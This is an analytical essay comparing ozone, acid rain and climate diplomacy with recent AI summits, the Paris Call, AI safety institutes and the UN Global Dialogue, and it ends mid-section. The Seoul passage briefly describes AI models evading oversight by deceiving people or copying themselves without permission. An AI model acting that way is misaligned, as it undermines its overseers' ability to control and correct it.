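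Twenty states signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that the convention disappointed many people because it provided for research, cooperation and monitoring but no controls. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Satellites had missed this "ozone hole" because their computers rejected readings so far below what the models predicted.

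According to *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005), governments acted at Montreal before the science had become clear, though people often say the opposite. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, told the US Senate that the case for controls had rested on unproven theories. Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and the available readings showed less ultraviolet radiation reaching the ground, not more. Most scientists considered the ozone hole an anomaly that might have natural causes. A scientific expedition was still in Antarctica investigating the hole in September 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs within about a decade.

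An international panel reported in March 1988 that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere too. Benedick says its report implicated CFCs "beyond dispute", but the sociologist Reiner Grundmann writes in *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) that the panel agreed that ozone was declining but not on why. Either way, the report came six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed.

Benedick also says that an agreed body of data and analysis was necessary for a political solution. This fits the rest of his testimony if the scientists agreed on what they knew and how uncertain it was. About 150 of them, from several countries, had spent more than a year on a joint assessment of the stratosphere. Governments could therefore argue from the same evidence about a danger nobody had confirmed. So Montreal probably depended on shared science, but not on a consensus that CFCs were already destroying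 the ozone layer.

### What the companies wanted

Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, which made the negotiations simpler but gave those companies a lot of influence. The European Community was the main opponent of controls. Benedick's team once found an official Community instruction typed on the letterhead of Atochem, the French producer.

American producers had a different interest. The United States had partly banned CFCs in spray cans in 1977, and its producers complained that this gave European companies an unfair advantage. A treaty would restrict their competitors too. In September 1986, before formal negotiations began, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users accepted international controls. Benedick attributes this to the growing scientific consensus, while Grundmann emphasises the producers' wish to compete under the same rules. Church Times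 adds that American industry may have feared lawsuits and had developed a less destructive alternative. European producers had access to the same science and kept resisting, so science alone probably doesn't explain why the American coalition accepted controls.

After the British government, which opposed strong controls, stopped funding the Antarctic research that had found the hole, the US Chemical Manufacturers Association paid for it. Benedick says the companies hoped that controls would be unnecessary but wanted to resolve the uncertainty "one way or the other".

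Substitutes for CFCs made agreement easier. Some already existed, such as roll-on deodorants and pump sprays. Others came after the treaty assured companies that the market for CFCs would shrink. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes, and AT&T announced a circuit-board cleaner derived from citrus fruit. Like stronger evidence, a cheap substitute can lead a company to accept a rule it would have refused before, even if the company still considers the danger unlikely.

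The protocol also made it costly to stay outside. Its Article 4 required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members, and provided for bans on products containing them. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend trade restrictions of this kind. Poorer countries had another objection, which an Indian diplomat summarised for Benedick as "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution". The parties later created a fund to help these countries switch to substitutes.

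As the evidence improved, governments expanded the list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90. The protocol had set up expert panels, which advised them on both the danger and the available technology. The protocol has halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026), but NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributes its size to the weather and considers the long-term recovery on track.

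### Epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas gives scientists more credit for Montreal than Grundmann does. In his theory, an *epistemic community* is a network of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem and how to test claims about it, and who want similar policies. These networks matter most when governments don't know what their own interests require. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) argues that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries gathered the evidence on CFCs, persuaded individuals and gained control of some channels through which governments made decisions. Above all, they influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest producer, which changed the situation for every other government and company.

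Grundmann objects that accounts like this one assume that knowledge leads naturally to policy. He thinks the American spray-can ban, the substitutes and commercial rivalry explain much of what happened. Haas's account does include politics, since his experts succeeded by influencing one powerful state and one powerful company. But *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on his work, includes both Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and another senior State Department official alongside the chemists. If the community is defined to include them, the claim that it influenced American policy is partly circular.

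The theory helps explain how people with access to power make a danger hard to ignore, but it is less useful for explaining why the companies and governments they reach respond so differently.

### Acid rain: measuring first

In 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued in a newspaper that sulphur dioxide from other countries was acidifying Swedish lakes. Other governments were sceptical, according to *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019). Members of an air pollution committee at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, thought sulphur was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. The Swedish delegate persuaded them to investigate by pointing out that fallout from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents. Eleven countries then measured the sulphur, and in 1977 they concluded that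 pollution from other countries measurably affected the air everywhere in Europe.

A wider monitoring programme, EMEP, began the same year and included the Soviet bloc. Valentin Sokolovsky, a Soviet negotiator, recalls the next talks in *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004), a history by people who took part. The British delegation doubted that acid rain crossed borders at all. EMEP's first results undermined that position in late 1978. West Germany and France, both large emitters, then raised a different objection, that the problem was not urgent for most of Europe.

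The convention governments signed in 1979 committed them to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and to reduce it "as far as possible". The Nordic countries had wanted specific cuts. Even the monitoring required a compromise, because the Soviet Union considered the location of its industry a military secret. It reported its total emissions and how much pollution crossed its western border, and a centre in Moscow did the calculations that would have revealed more.

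Many of the governments had little interest in lakes. Lars Björkbom, a Swedish negotiator, writes in the same book that both blocs wanted a safe subject so they could keep talking during the Cold War. Sokolovsky gives more weight to ecological concern, though he also describes a Soviet search for a diplomatic success. On either account, this was an incompletely theorized agreement, meaning that the parties agreed on what to do without agreeing on why.

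West Germany changed its position in 1982, after scientists and newspapers warned that its forests were dying. Grennfelt and colleagues say that the warnings were often exaggerated and that researchers struggled to establish how much of the damage acid rain had caused. German politicians therefore came to share the Nordic diagnosis partly because of evidence that was weaker than it seemed.

About twenty countries agreed in Helsinki in 1985 to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 level by 1993. The United States and Britain refused to sign, arguing that the figure had no scientific basis, and Björkbom concedes that they were right. According to Dieter Jost, a German negotiator, policymakers had convinced themselves in a single afternoon and evening by estimating what filters on power plants could achieve. The Soviet Union could sign easily because it was already replacing coal and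 oil with gas. Björkbom thinks Britain later stopped resisting because the government had defeated the coal miners' union and could deregulate the energy industry. If so, Britain changed its position at least partly because its costs had changed, rather than because it had learned more about the damage to lakes.

### How a computer model shaped the 1994 protocol

A further equal percentage cut would have been expensive, and much of the money would have been spent where it did little good. The negotiators wanted to make cuts where they would protect the most nature for the least money, which took four steps.

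1. EMEP's scientists estimated how much of each country's sulphur fell on each square of a grid covering Europe. People called the resulting tables "blame matrices".
2. Countries mapped their *critical loads*. A critical load is the highest yearly deposition that is unlikely to harm an ecosystem in the long term. Each government was asked to map its own territory, using shared methods, which made the results harder to dismiss as a foreign accusation.
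3. Modellers estimated what each further cut would cost in each country.
4. A computer model called RAINS combined this information to find the cheapest set of cuts that would meet a chosen environmental target.

Scientists from East and West had been developing RAINS since 1983 at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. In simplified form, the model chooses emissions *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on for each country to minimise the total cost of the cuts,

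*C*₁(*E*₁) + *C*₂(*E*₂) + …,

while keeping the deposition in every square *j* at or below a target *D*ⱼ:

*t*₁ⱼ*E*₁ + *t*₂ⱼ*E*₂ + … ≤ *D*ⱼ.

Here *t*₁ⱼ is the share of the first country's emissions that falls on square *j*. A country therefore has to cut more if its emissions fall on sensitive ground or if it can cut them cheaply.

The negotiators still had to choose the targets. Early results showed that no feasible policy would bring deposition below the critical load everywhere. The negotiators asked each government to set a target for its own territory, but a strict target in one country could force expensive cuts on its neighbours, and some governments never submitted one. The negotiators dropped this approach in 1992. Norway's delegation suggested reducing the excess over the critical load by the same percentage everywhere, and the final negotiating scenario used 60%. For example,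 a square with a critical load of 10 units and a deposition of 60 has an excess of 50. Cutting that excess by 60% leaves 20, so the target would be 30. A hardier square with a critical load of 40 and the same deposition would have a target of 48.

Negotiators started the final talks on the 1994 Oslo protocol from one of the RAINS scenarios. They also had results from two other models, which helped them judge how much depended on the modellers' assumptions, but the 60% figure was still a political choice. Sliggers and Kakebeeke's contributors estimate that the protocol cost several billion euros a year less than equal percentage cuts giving the same protection. IIASA's *The RAINS Model* says that the model kept negotiators from getting sidetracked by scientific details. That is the developer's own assessment, but it fits what happened. Norway could care about fish and Germany about trees without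 ranking them, because a critical load could represent either.

The model also came late. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that governments reached both the 1985 sulphur agreement and the Vienna Convention without one. European emissions of sulphur dioxide have since fallen by at least 80% from their peak, but the treaties were not the only cause. Emissions in Eastern Europe fell substantially only after communist governments and much of their industry collapsed around 1990.

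### Climate: agreement without enough action

In 1992 governments adopted a framework convention on climate change, which aims to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" but does not define "dangerous". They already had a scientific body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summaries governments approve line by line. Benedick had proposed such a body in 1987. Some officials who usually opposed environmental measures supported the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science, while environmental groups feared that politics would distort the science.

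The 1997 Kyoto protocol required industrial countries to cut their emissions by an average of 5% from the 1990 level by 2008–2012. Talks on new terms failed in Copenhagen in 2009. The 2015 Paris agreement set a limit on warming but let each country choose its own contribution to meeting it. Meanwhile, scientists became much more confident that people were causing the warming, but emissions still rose.

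Scientific disagreement can't be the main reason the climate and CFC cases turned out differently. Grundmann points out that scientists disagreed about how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The IPCC's 2013 range of 1.5 to 4.5°C covered futures from manageable to catastrophic, so the parties may never have had a full shared diagnosis. But emissions did not start falling after the panel narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021, and governments had restricted CFCs when they knew much less about the harm.

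Costs and interests explain more. Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, cars, farms and homes in every country, while CFCs came from a few factories. Cutting emissions is also a prisoner's dilemma, so governments can agree about the danger and each still leave the cuts to others.

Grundmann calls ozone a "tame" problem, with a clear solution, and climate a "wicked" one, where people disagree even about what would count as success. The distinction is useful, but it is easier to apply once the outcome is known. Benedick recalls that when the ozone talks began, few gamblers would have bet on their success.

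### Which of these conditions does AI meet?

GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* attributes the Montreal Protocol's success partly to clear stakes, accessible substitutes and few parties. Three treaties are too few to show which condition matters most, and people remember the ozone treaty because it worked. Still, the two successes shared several features that were weaker or absent in climate policy.

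AI most resembles CFCs in its number of producers. Only a few companies build frontier models, much as five dominated CFC production. But a trained model is a file that anyone with a copy can pass on, whereas making CFCs required a factory. Harms such as biased hiring software or voice-cloning fraud also involve many more companies than those few.

Only some uses of AI have substitutes. A developer can license an illustrator's work instead of taking it without permission, or sell a specialised system in place of a general one. But a company that fears losing a race for the most capable model has no obvious substitute for winning it. DuPont could expect to sell the replacement for its own product, and a method that made powerful models safe at little cost would put AI companies in a similar position. It would make agreement easier even if they still disagreed about the danger.

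Measurement is harder for AI than it was for acid rain. Norway could measure sulphur in its own rain without Britain's permission, while much of the evidence about a frontier model is inside the company that built it. Regulators can count the computing power used in training or test what a model can do, but scientists don't know what level of capability would lead to loss of control, so neither method gives regulators the equivalent of a critical load. They could measure fraud or job losses more directly, but would still have to work out how much AI had contributed.

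The biggest difference may be speed. Twenty-seven years passed between Odén's article and the Oslo protocol, and the 1979 convention took more than three years to enter into force. AI companies can release several generations of models in that time. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, and that coordination can fail even when everyone agrees on the problem. An AI framework would therefore need a way to change its rules without a new treaty each time.

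Some AI companies may have the same motive as the American CFC producers. A company that already pays for extensive safety tests has a commercial reason to want its competitors to pay for them too, whatever it believes about the danger. Those competitors may suspect it of designing the rules to suit itself.

The ozone negotiators were also lucky that the damage they faced was reversible. Chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled before ozone suddenly collapsed, but the hole closed again each year and the layer could recover over decades. Acid rain, too, left most of Europe time to respond after the first lakes and forests were damaged. Grey and Segerie note that nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe in this way. A framework that becomes strict only after visible damage could work for fraud, but it would be a poor defence against permanent loss of control.

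## What did the AI summits agree on?

Governments have held four large AI summits since November 2023. The series resembles the first stage of a framework convention, except that the declarations are not treaties and each host has a lot of say over the subject. According to TIME, the summits began as a place for governments to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI, but the declaration from the fourth summit, in New Delhi, does not contain the word "risk".

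### Bletchley and Seoul

At the first summit, Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration gives each side of the dispute over present harms and catastrophe its own paragraph. One covers bias, privacy, fairness and human rights, and calls all of these issues "critically important". The next covers frontier models and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Governments that feared discrimination and governments that feared loss of control could both sign, since neither had to say which was worse. The words "either deliberate or unintentional" also left open whether a catastrophe would come from criminals or from the AI itself.

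The governments made mild promises. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and each could decide for itself what was appropriate. They also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding, support a network of researchers and meet again in 2024. The agreement was procedural, but the American and Chinese governments had now both accepted in writing that AI might do catastrophic harm.

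The more practical talks involved fewer countries. On the second day, ten countries and the EU, but not China, met ten companies to discuss testing new models, as the chair recorded in *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023). The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, which the Australian government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China, Brazil and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but are not on the Seoul list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. The ministers were much more specific about the danger than the governments at Bletchley had been, and described two ways a model could pose "severe risks". It might meaningfully help non-state actors to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or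 it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

The ministers pointed to existing treaties when addressing weapons, but on the danger of AI evading oversight they noted the importance of gathering more data. A minister who doubted that AI would ever escape control could therefore still sign.

Ministers at the Seoul summit came closer to a substantive agreement than those at any other summit. They planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe unless someone reduced it, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. The plan set no limits, and a minister could keep the promise by considering a proposal and rejecting it. But it had a subject and a deadline, and outsiders could check whether ministers had met it. Sixteen AI companies also made safety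 commitments at Seoul that relied on thresholds.

The agenda had already begun to widen in Seoul, where the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and the ministers gave each its own part of their statement. This let governments that mainly wanted investment or access to AI take part in talks about safety. It also made it easier for a later host to concentrate on innovation and inclusivity.

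### Two refusals in Paris

France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025. According to TVC News, governments and companies had agreed that the summit would define red lines for AI, but Paris "went the other way". The summit's declaration was titled *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Digital Watch, 2025). Its priorities included the future of work, sustainability and avoiding market concentration, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The word "safe" remained in a list of adjectives that also included "open", "inclusive" and "ethical".

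The Paris statement covered job losses and monopolies more fully than the earlier statements did, and Bletchley had barely touched these dangers. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries signed, including China and India. HRD's count of 64 signatories also includes bodies such as the EU and the African Union Commission. The summit also produced an observatory, led by the International Energy Agency, to track AI's effect on energy use.

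The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, said it did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The American position has to be inferred from a speech by Vice President JD Vance, which ITPro quotes in *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. Vance told delegates that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies and "mean paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". He added that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening screws" on its technology companies.

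Britain said the statement did too little about governance and security, while Vance objected to governments doing too much. If France had added firm duties to satisfy Britain, it would have given the United States another reason to refuse.

Britain's complaint that the Paris statement offered too little on governance and national security is hard to accept as its full reason for not signing. A year later it signed the New Delhi declaration, which offers even less on both. Chatham House, a British research institute, says the government had promised to regulate AI but instead concentrated on attracting American investment and aligning its business environment with that of the United States. Britain may therefore have stayed out of the Paris statement partly to avoid breaking with the United States. Still, the complaint had merit. The Paris statement covered only civilian uses of AI, but so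 had earlier summit texts, and the ministers in Seoul had still discussed terrorists and biological weapons.

Some people who feared catastrophe were also disappointed. Anthropic called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". In Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, the physicist Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called vague pledges a step backwards. He wanted governments to turn the companies' voluntary promises into a requirement to test new systems before release and share the results.

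### What New Delhi gained and dropped

The fourth summit, India's AI Impact Summit, took place in February 2026. Eighty-seven countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed its declaration, according to the list published with the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The United States, Britain and China all endorsed it, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations.

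The declaration is mostly about access to AI, with sections on affordable computing resources, science, skills, energy efficiency and the spread of useful applications. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* says the focus shifted from safety to diffusion because much of the world worries that economic barriers, regulation or unsuitable systems will exclude people from AI. A summit devoted to rogue models would have left out what governments with this worry see as the main danger.

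In the 2023 Bletchley text, governments wrote that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks and of actions to address them is especially urgent". In 2026 they wrote that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The 2026 text also omits the words "safety" and "human rights". It drops "inclusive" and "sustainable", which were in the title of the Paris statement, and "governance", which Britain had wanted more of.

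The word "voluntary", by contrast, appears ten times. The governments "take note" of a charter on spreading AI, a network of scientific institutions, a playbook on training workers and several other initiatives, without promising to use or pay for any of them. So the declaration was weak on access as well as on safety. It offered poor countries that feared exclusion shared tools and advice they could choose to adopt, but no computing power.

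These changes probably helped to win over the United States. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*. His government could still endorse a text that left governance out and described its initiatives as voluntary. Brookings suggests that the endorsement might show some openness to non-binding cooperation, but it might equally show that Washington saw nothing in the text to object to.

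The bargaining had finished before the leaders arrived, so governments were invited to endorse a finished document. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, matches the final text almost word for word, with the letters A, B and C where the list of countries would go. China could endorse the declaration despite being nearly absent from the summit, which was held in the week of Chinese New Year.

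Critics told Dawn that the declaration was too generic to protect the public. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) argues more specifically that the declaration sets out principles but no way to hold anyone accountable for following them.

The new names only partly explain this shift. The agenda had begun to widen at Seoul, and the American government changed between Seoul and Paris. The names probably reflected a change in what governments wanted and then made it easier to go further, since "action" and "impact" fit whatever the host wants to discuss, while a "safety" summit has to address danger.

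### Smaller groups in 2026

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Évian in France in June 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues describe the meeting in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one calling for a safer digital space for minors. They committed to AI systems suited to the user's age, such as chatbots that change their language for children, and to coordinated measures against AI-generated images of child abuse. None of their texts mentioned the Hiroshima process, the G7's own voluntary scheme for developers of advanced AI.

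Child protection was easier to agree on because the leaders largely shared a view of the harm. They would all have accepted that abuse images are harmful and that stopping them need not wait for better forecasts. They had more to disagree about on harms other than abuse. The French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* reports that France's ambassador for digital affairs also worries about children's emotional dependence on AI and its effects on their thinking. Those harms are harder to measure, and a parent and a chatbot company can interpret "suited to the user's age" differently.

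In November, President Emmanuel Macron tried to revive the subject of Bletchley with a smaller group of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. He brought them together to agree on the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The signatories named cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, misaligned models and loss of control as dangers. Macron declared that everyone shared the assessment and had made commitments. But the United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

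Sources differ on who signed the Paris declaration. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one of the companies, Sakana AI.

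Some of the promises are concrete. Developers agreed to have a way of shutting their models down, even during training and internal use. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and policymakers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Other promises leave more to the developers' judgement. Developers will support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and also "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company that thinks the risk is small can therefore conclude that it need not change anything, so what each company does still depends on how dangerous it thinks its models are. On incidents, the signatories recognised the value of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

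The developers reached a similar compromise on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Several signatories, including Mistral and Black Forest Labs, release such models. In a single sentence, the developers acknowledged both the danger of people removing a model's safeguards and the importance of preserving the benefits of openness, but they promised nothing specific about either.

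CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said that the Paris Call lacked teeth. That criticism is largely fair, since the text sets no common limit on risk, no deadline and no penalty. Signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this means little in a country whose authorities have none. However, the critics' alternative might have had even fewer signatories, and journalists and employees can at least question a company about its public promise to be able to shut down its models.

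### Do more signatures mean weaker duties?

| Text | Countries that signed | US | UK | China | Most definite promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Study frontier risks and meet again |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | Yes | Yes | No | Work on thresholds for severe risks before the next summit |
| Paris summit, 2025 | 58 | No | No | Yes | Track AI's energy use |
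| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Share voluntary tools and guidance |
| Évian, 2026 (minors) | 7 | Yes | Yes | No | Act together against AI-generated abuse images |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 6 or 9 | No | Reports differ | No | Be able to shut models down |

At first sight, summit agreements with more signatories seem to promise less. Chatham House warns more generally that negotiators who need everyone's consent may weaken an agreement to get it. New Delhi fits this pattern best, with the most signatories and the fewest definite promises.

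The rest of the table fits less well. The Paris summit statement had a broad subject and weak duties, yet the United States and Britain did not sign it. The Paris Call had a narrow subject and few signatories, but it hedged its most important duty twice. Even a small group needs wording that its most reluctant member will accept, and in November that member may well have been a company. The number of signatures also depends on how many governments the host invites. Every country represented at Bletchley signed the declaration, whereas people from more than 100 countries attended the Paris summit.

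The summits' breadth probably brought in governments that cared more about access or jobs than about loss of control. The United States more likely came back because of the voluntary wording. The summits gave up their plan to set thresholds and their agreement on what the danger was. They did not trade strong duties for signatures, because they had never had strong duties.

A government's signature on such a text is also weak evidence of what it believes, because it gives up almost nothing by signing. Iran, Israel and the United States could all endorse the New Delhi declaration without moving any closer in their views of AI.

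The environmental treaties avoided part of this problem by each covering a fixed subject. Governments that signed the Vienna Convention knew that the next meeting would be about ozone, whoever hosted it. The AI summits had no fixed subject, so although the ministers at Seoul could set a deadline for Paris, they could not make the French hosts focus the summit on thresholds.

### The institutions that outlasted the declarations

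Defenders of the summits can reply that the declarations matter less than the institutions the summits produced. At Bletchley, the United States announced an AI Safety Institute (Privacy Laws & Business, *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI*, 2023), and Britain set up its own that year. At Seoul, governments agreed to link such institutes in an international network (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024), whose members have since run joint tests. Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular scientific assessment. This work continued when the summits moved on to other subjects.

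The British and American AI safety institutes have lasted partly by changing their names. The British body is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Tanner and colleagues report that the American centre announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It did so under a government that rejects global governance of AI, so the centre has probably been more durable than any promise in the declarations.

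The institutes are still weak compared with the companies. Chatham House notes that regulators generally depend on what developers report or on access they grant voluntarily. It adds that Britain's initial £100 million for its institute, over two years, is less than the largest AI companies spend in a week. Governments can also sideline their own institutes. In an executive order of June 2026, the US government asked companies to give it up to 30 days of access to new models before release, but put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the American centre's evaluations will be connected to this scheme.

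Britain's institute has had more influence. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to Andy Burnham, now the prime minister, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. "How far this goes is highly uncertain", it added. Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

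At the same hearing, Burnham called on all nations to accept that people must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Britain wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact", named after the city where their leaders will meet that November (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

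Governments could accept the principle of human control for different reasons. One may be thinking of an engineer who can shut down a data centre, and another of an official who reviews an automated decision to refuse someone a pension. Independent checks will be harder to agree on. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and the American order rules out compulsory licensing of models.

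Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" and lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as likely obstacles. Britain could make the checks voluntary to keep the United States and China in, or keep them compulsory and go ahead with fewer countries. Waiting would also delay Britain's own AI law, because the government has put the international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Members of parliament are pressing for stronger oversight now.

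## What can the United Nations and US–China talks settle?

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, has a fixed list of themes, whereas the AI summits changed their subject with each host. *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution that governments adopted by consensus, lists seven: safe and trustworthy AI; *capacity-building* (helping countries gain the computing power, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI); AI's social, economic and cultural effects; compatibility between national rules; human rights; transparency and human oversight; and open-source AI. The resolution does not rank them, so a government could support it whatever it thought the main danger was.

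### How the Global Dialogue works

The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Governments do not negotiate this summary or vote on it. According to the United Nations, this lets every country take part on an equal footing, without the constraints of formal negotiation. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society groups, argues that a summary nobody has negotiated carries less political weight. Both points are fair, because a government whose words don't commit it to anything can speak more freely but can also ignore the result.

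The UN talks exclude military AI. Negotiators wrote this limit into a June 2025 draft, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. This exclusion presumably made the resolution easier for military powers to accept, but it also keeps some of the most dangerous uses of AI out of the only forum open to every country.

The UN invited all 193 of its members to Geneva, and 163 sent delegations. The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder because governments that have so far only had to list their priorities will have to agree on some. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments in order "to agree on common understandings on priority areas". The New York session may also be the last. Tanner and colleagues report that participants at a July meeting pointed out that the Dialogue's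 mandate covers only one more session, although the General Assembly can extend it.

### Who put what first

Before the Geneva session, the UN asked governments, companies, civil society groups and academics for written submissions and received 1,532. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. IT-Online reports that transparency, accountability, human oversight and AI's social and economic effects also ranked high.

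The form may make the split look larger than it is. Respondents could pick up to four of the seven themes, without ranking them. The rankings therefore presumably reflect how many members of each group picked each theme, and many governments may have picked both capacity-building and safety. Respondents were also self-selected, so the results can't be taken as the views of companies or civil society groups in general.

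Those who picked safety did not all have the same dangers in mind. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, picked safety and capacity-building but not human rights or transparency, which it proposed discussing under AI safety. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, also picked safety in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), citing growing evidence of harm and the reliance on voluntary measures. The total for safety can therefore include both a trade association and its critics, who hope for different rules.

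Many governments see exclusion from AI as a danger in its own right. In Geneva, the Group of 77 and China (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It described transparency, human oversight and safeguards against bias as essential, but insisted that countries also need concrete support to put them into practice. It wanted people to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, money and technology.

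Neither the bloc nor Japan and Türkiye mentioned human rights, according to three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). But the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted international human rights law to be the basis for governing AI. So did the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. The scholars conclude that countries are divided over whether the world needs a human rights approach to AI.

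That is probably true, but the omission of human rights from the bloc's statement is weak evidence for it. Uruguay delivered that statement for more than 130 countries, and it included human rights when it spoke for itself. A bloc's statement contains what all its members will accept, so the omission may show only that some members objected or that nobody insisted. The bloc did call for respect for international law, which includes human rights treaties, so members who care about those treaties could read the statement as covering them without committing the others to that reading.

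The largest powers did not engage with one another's concerns. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent a White House adviser, who stressed adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. The Chinese ambassador defended each country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). The ambassador was presumably objecting to American pressure on other countries not to buy Chinese technology.

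### What the co-chairs recorded

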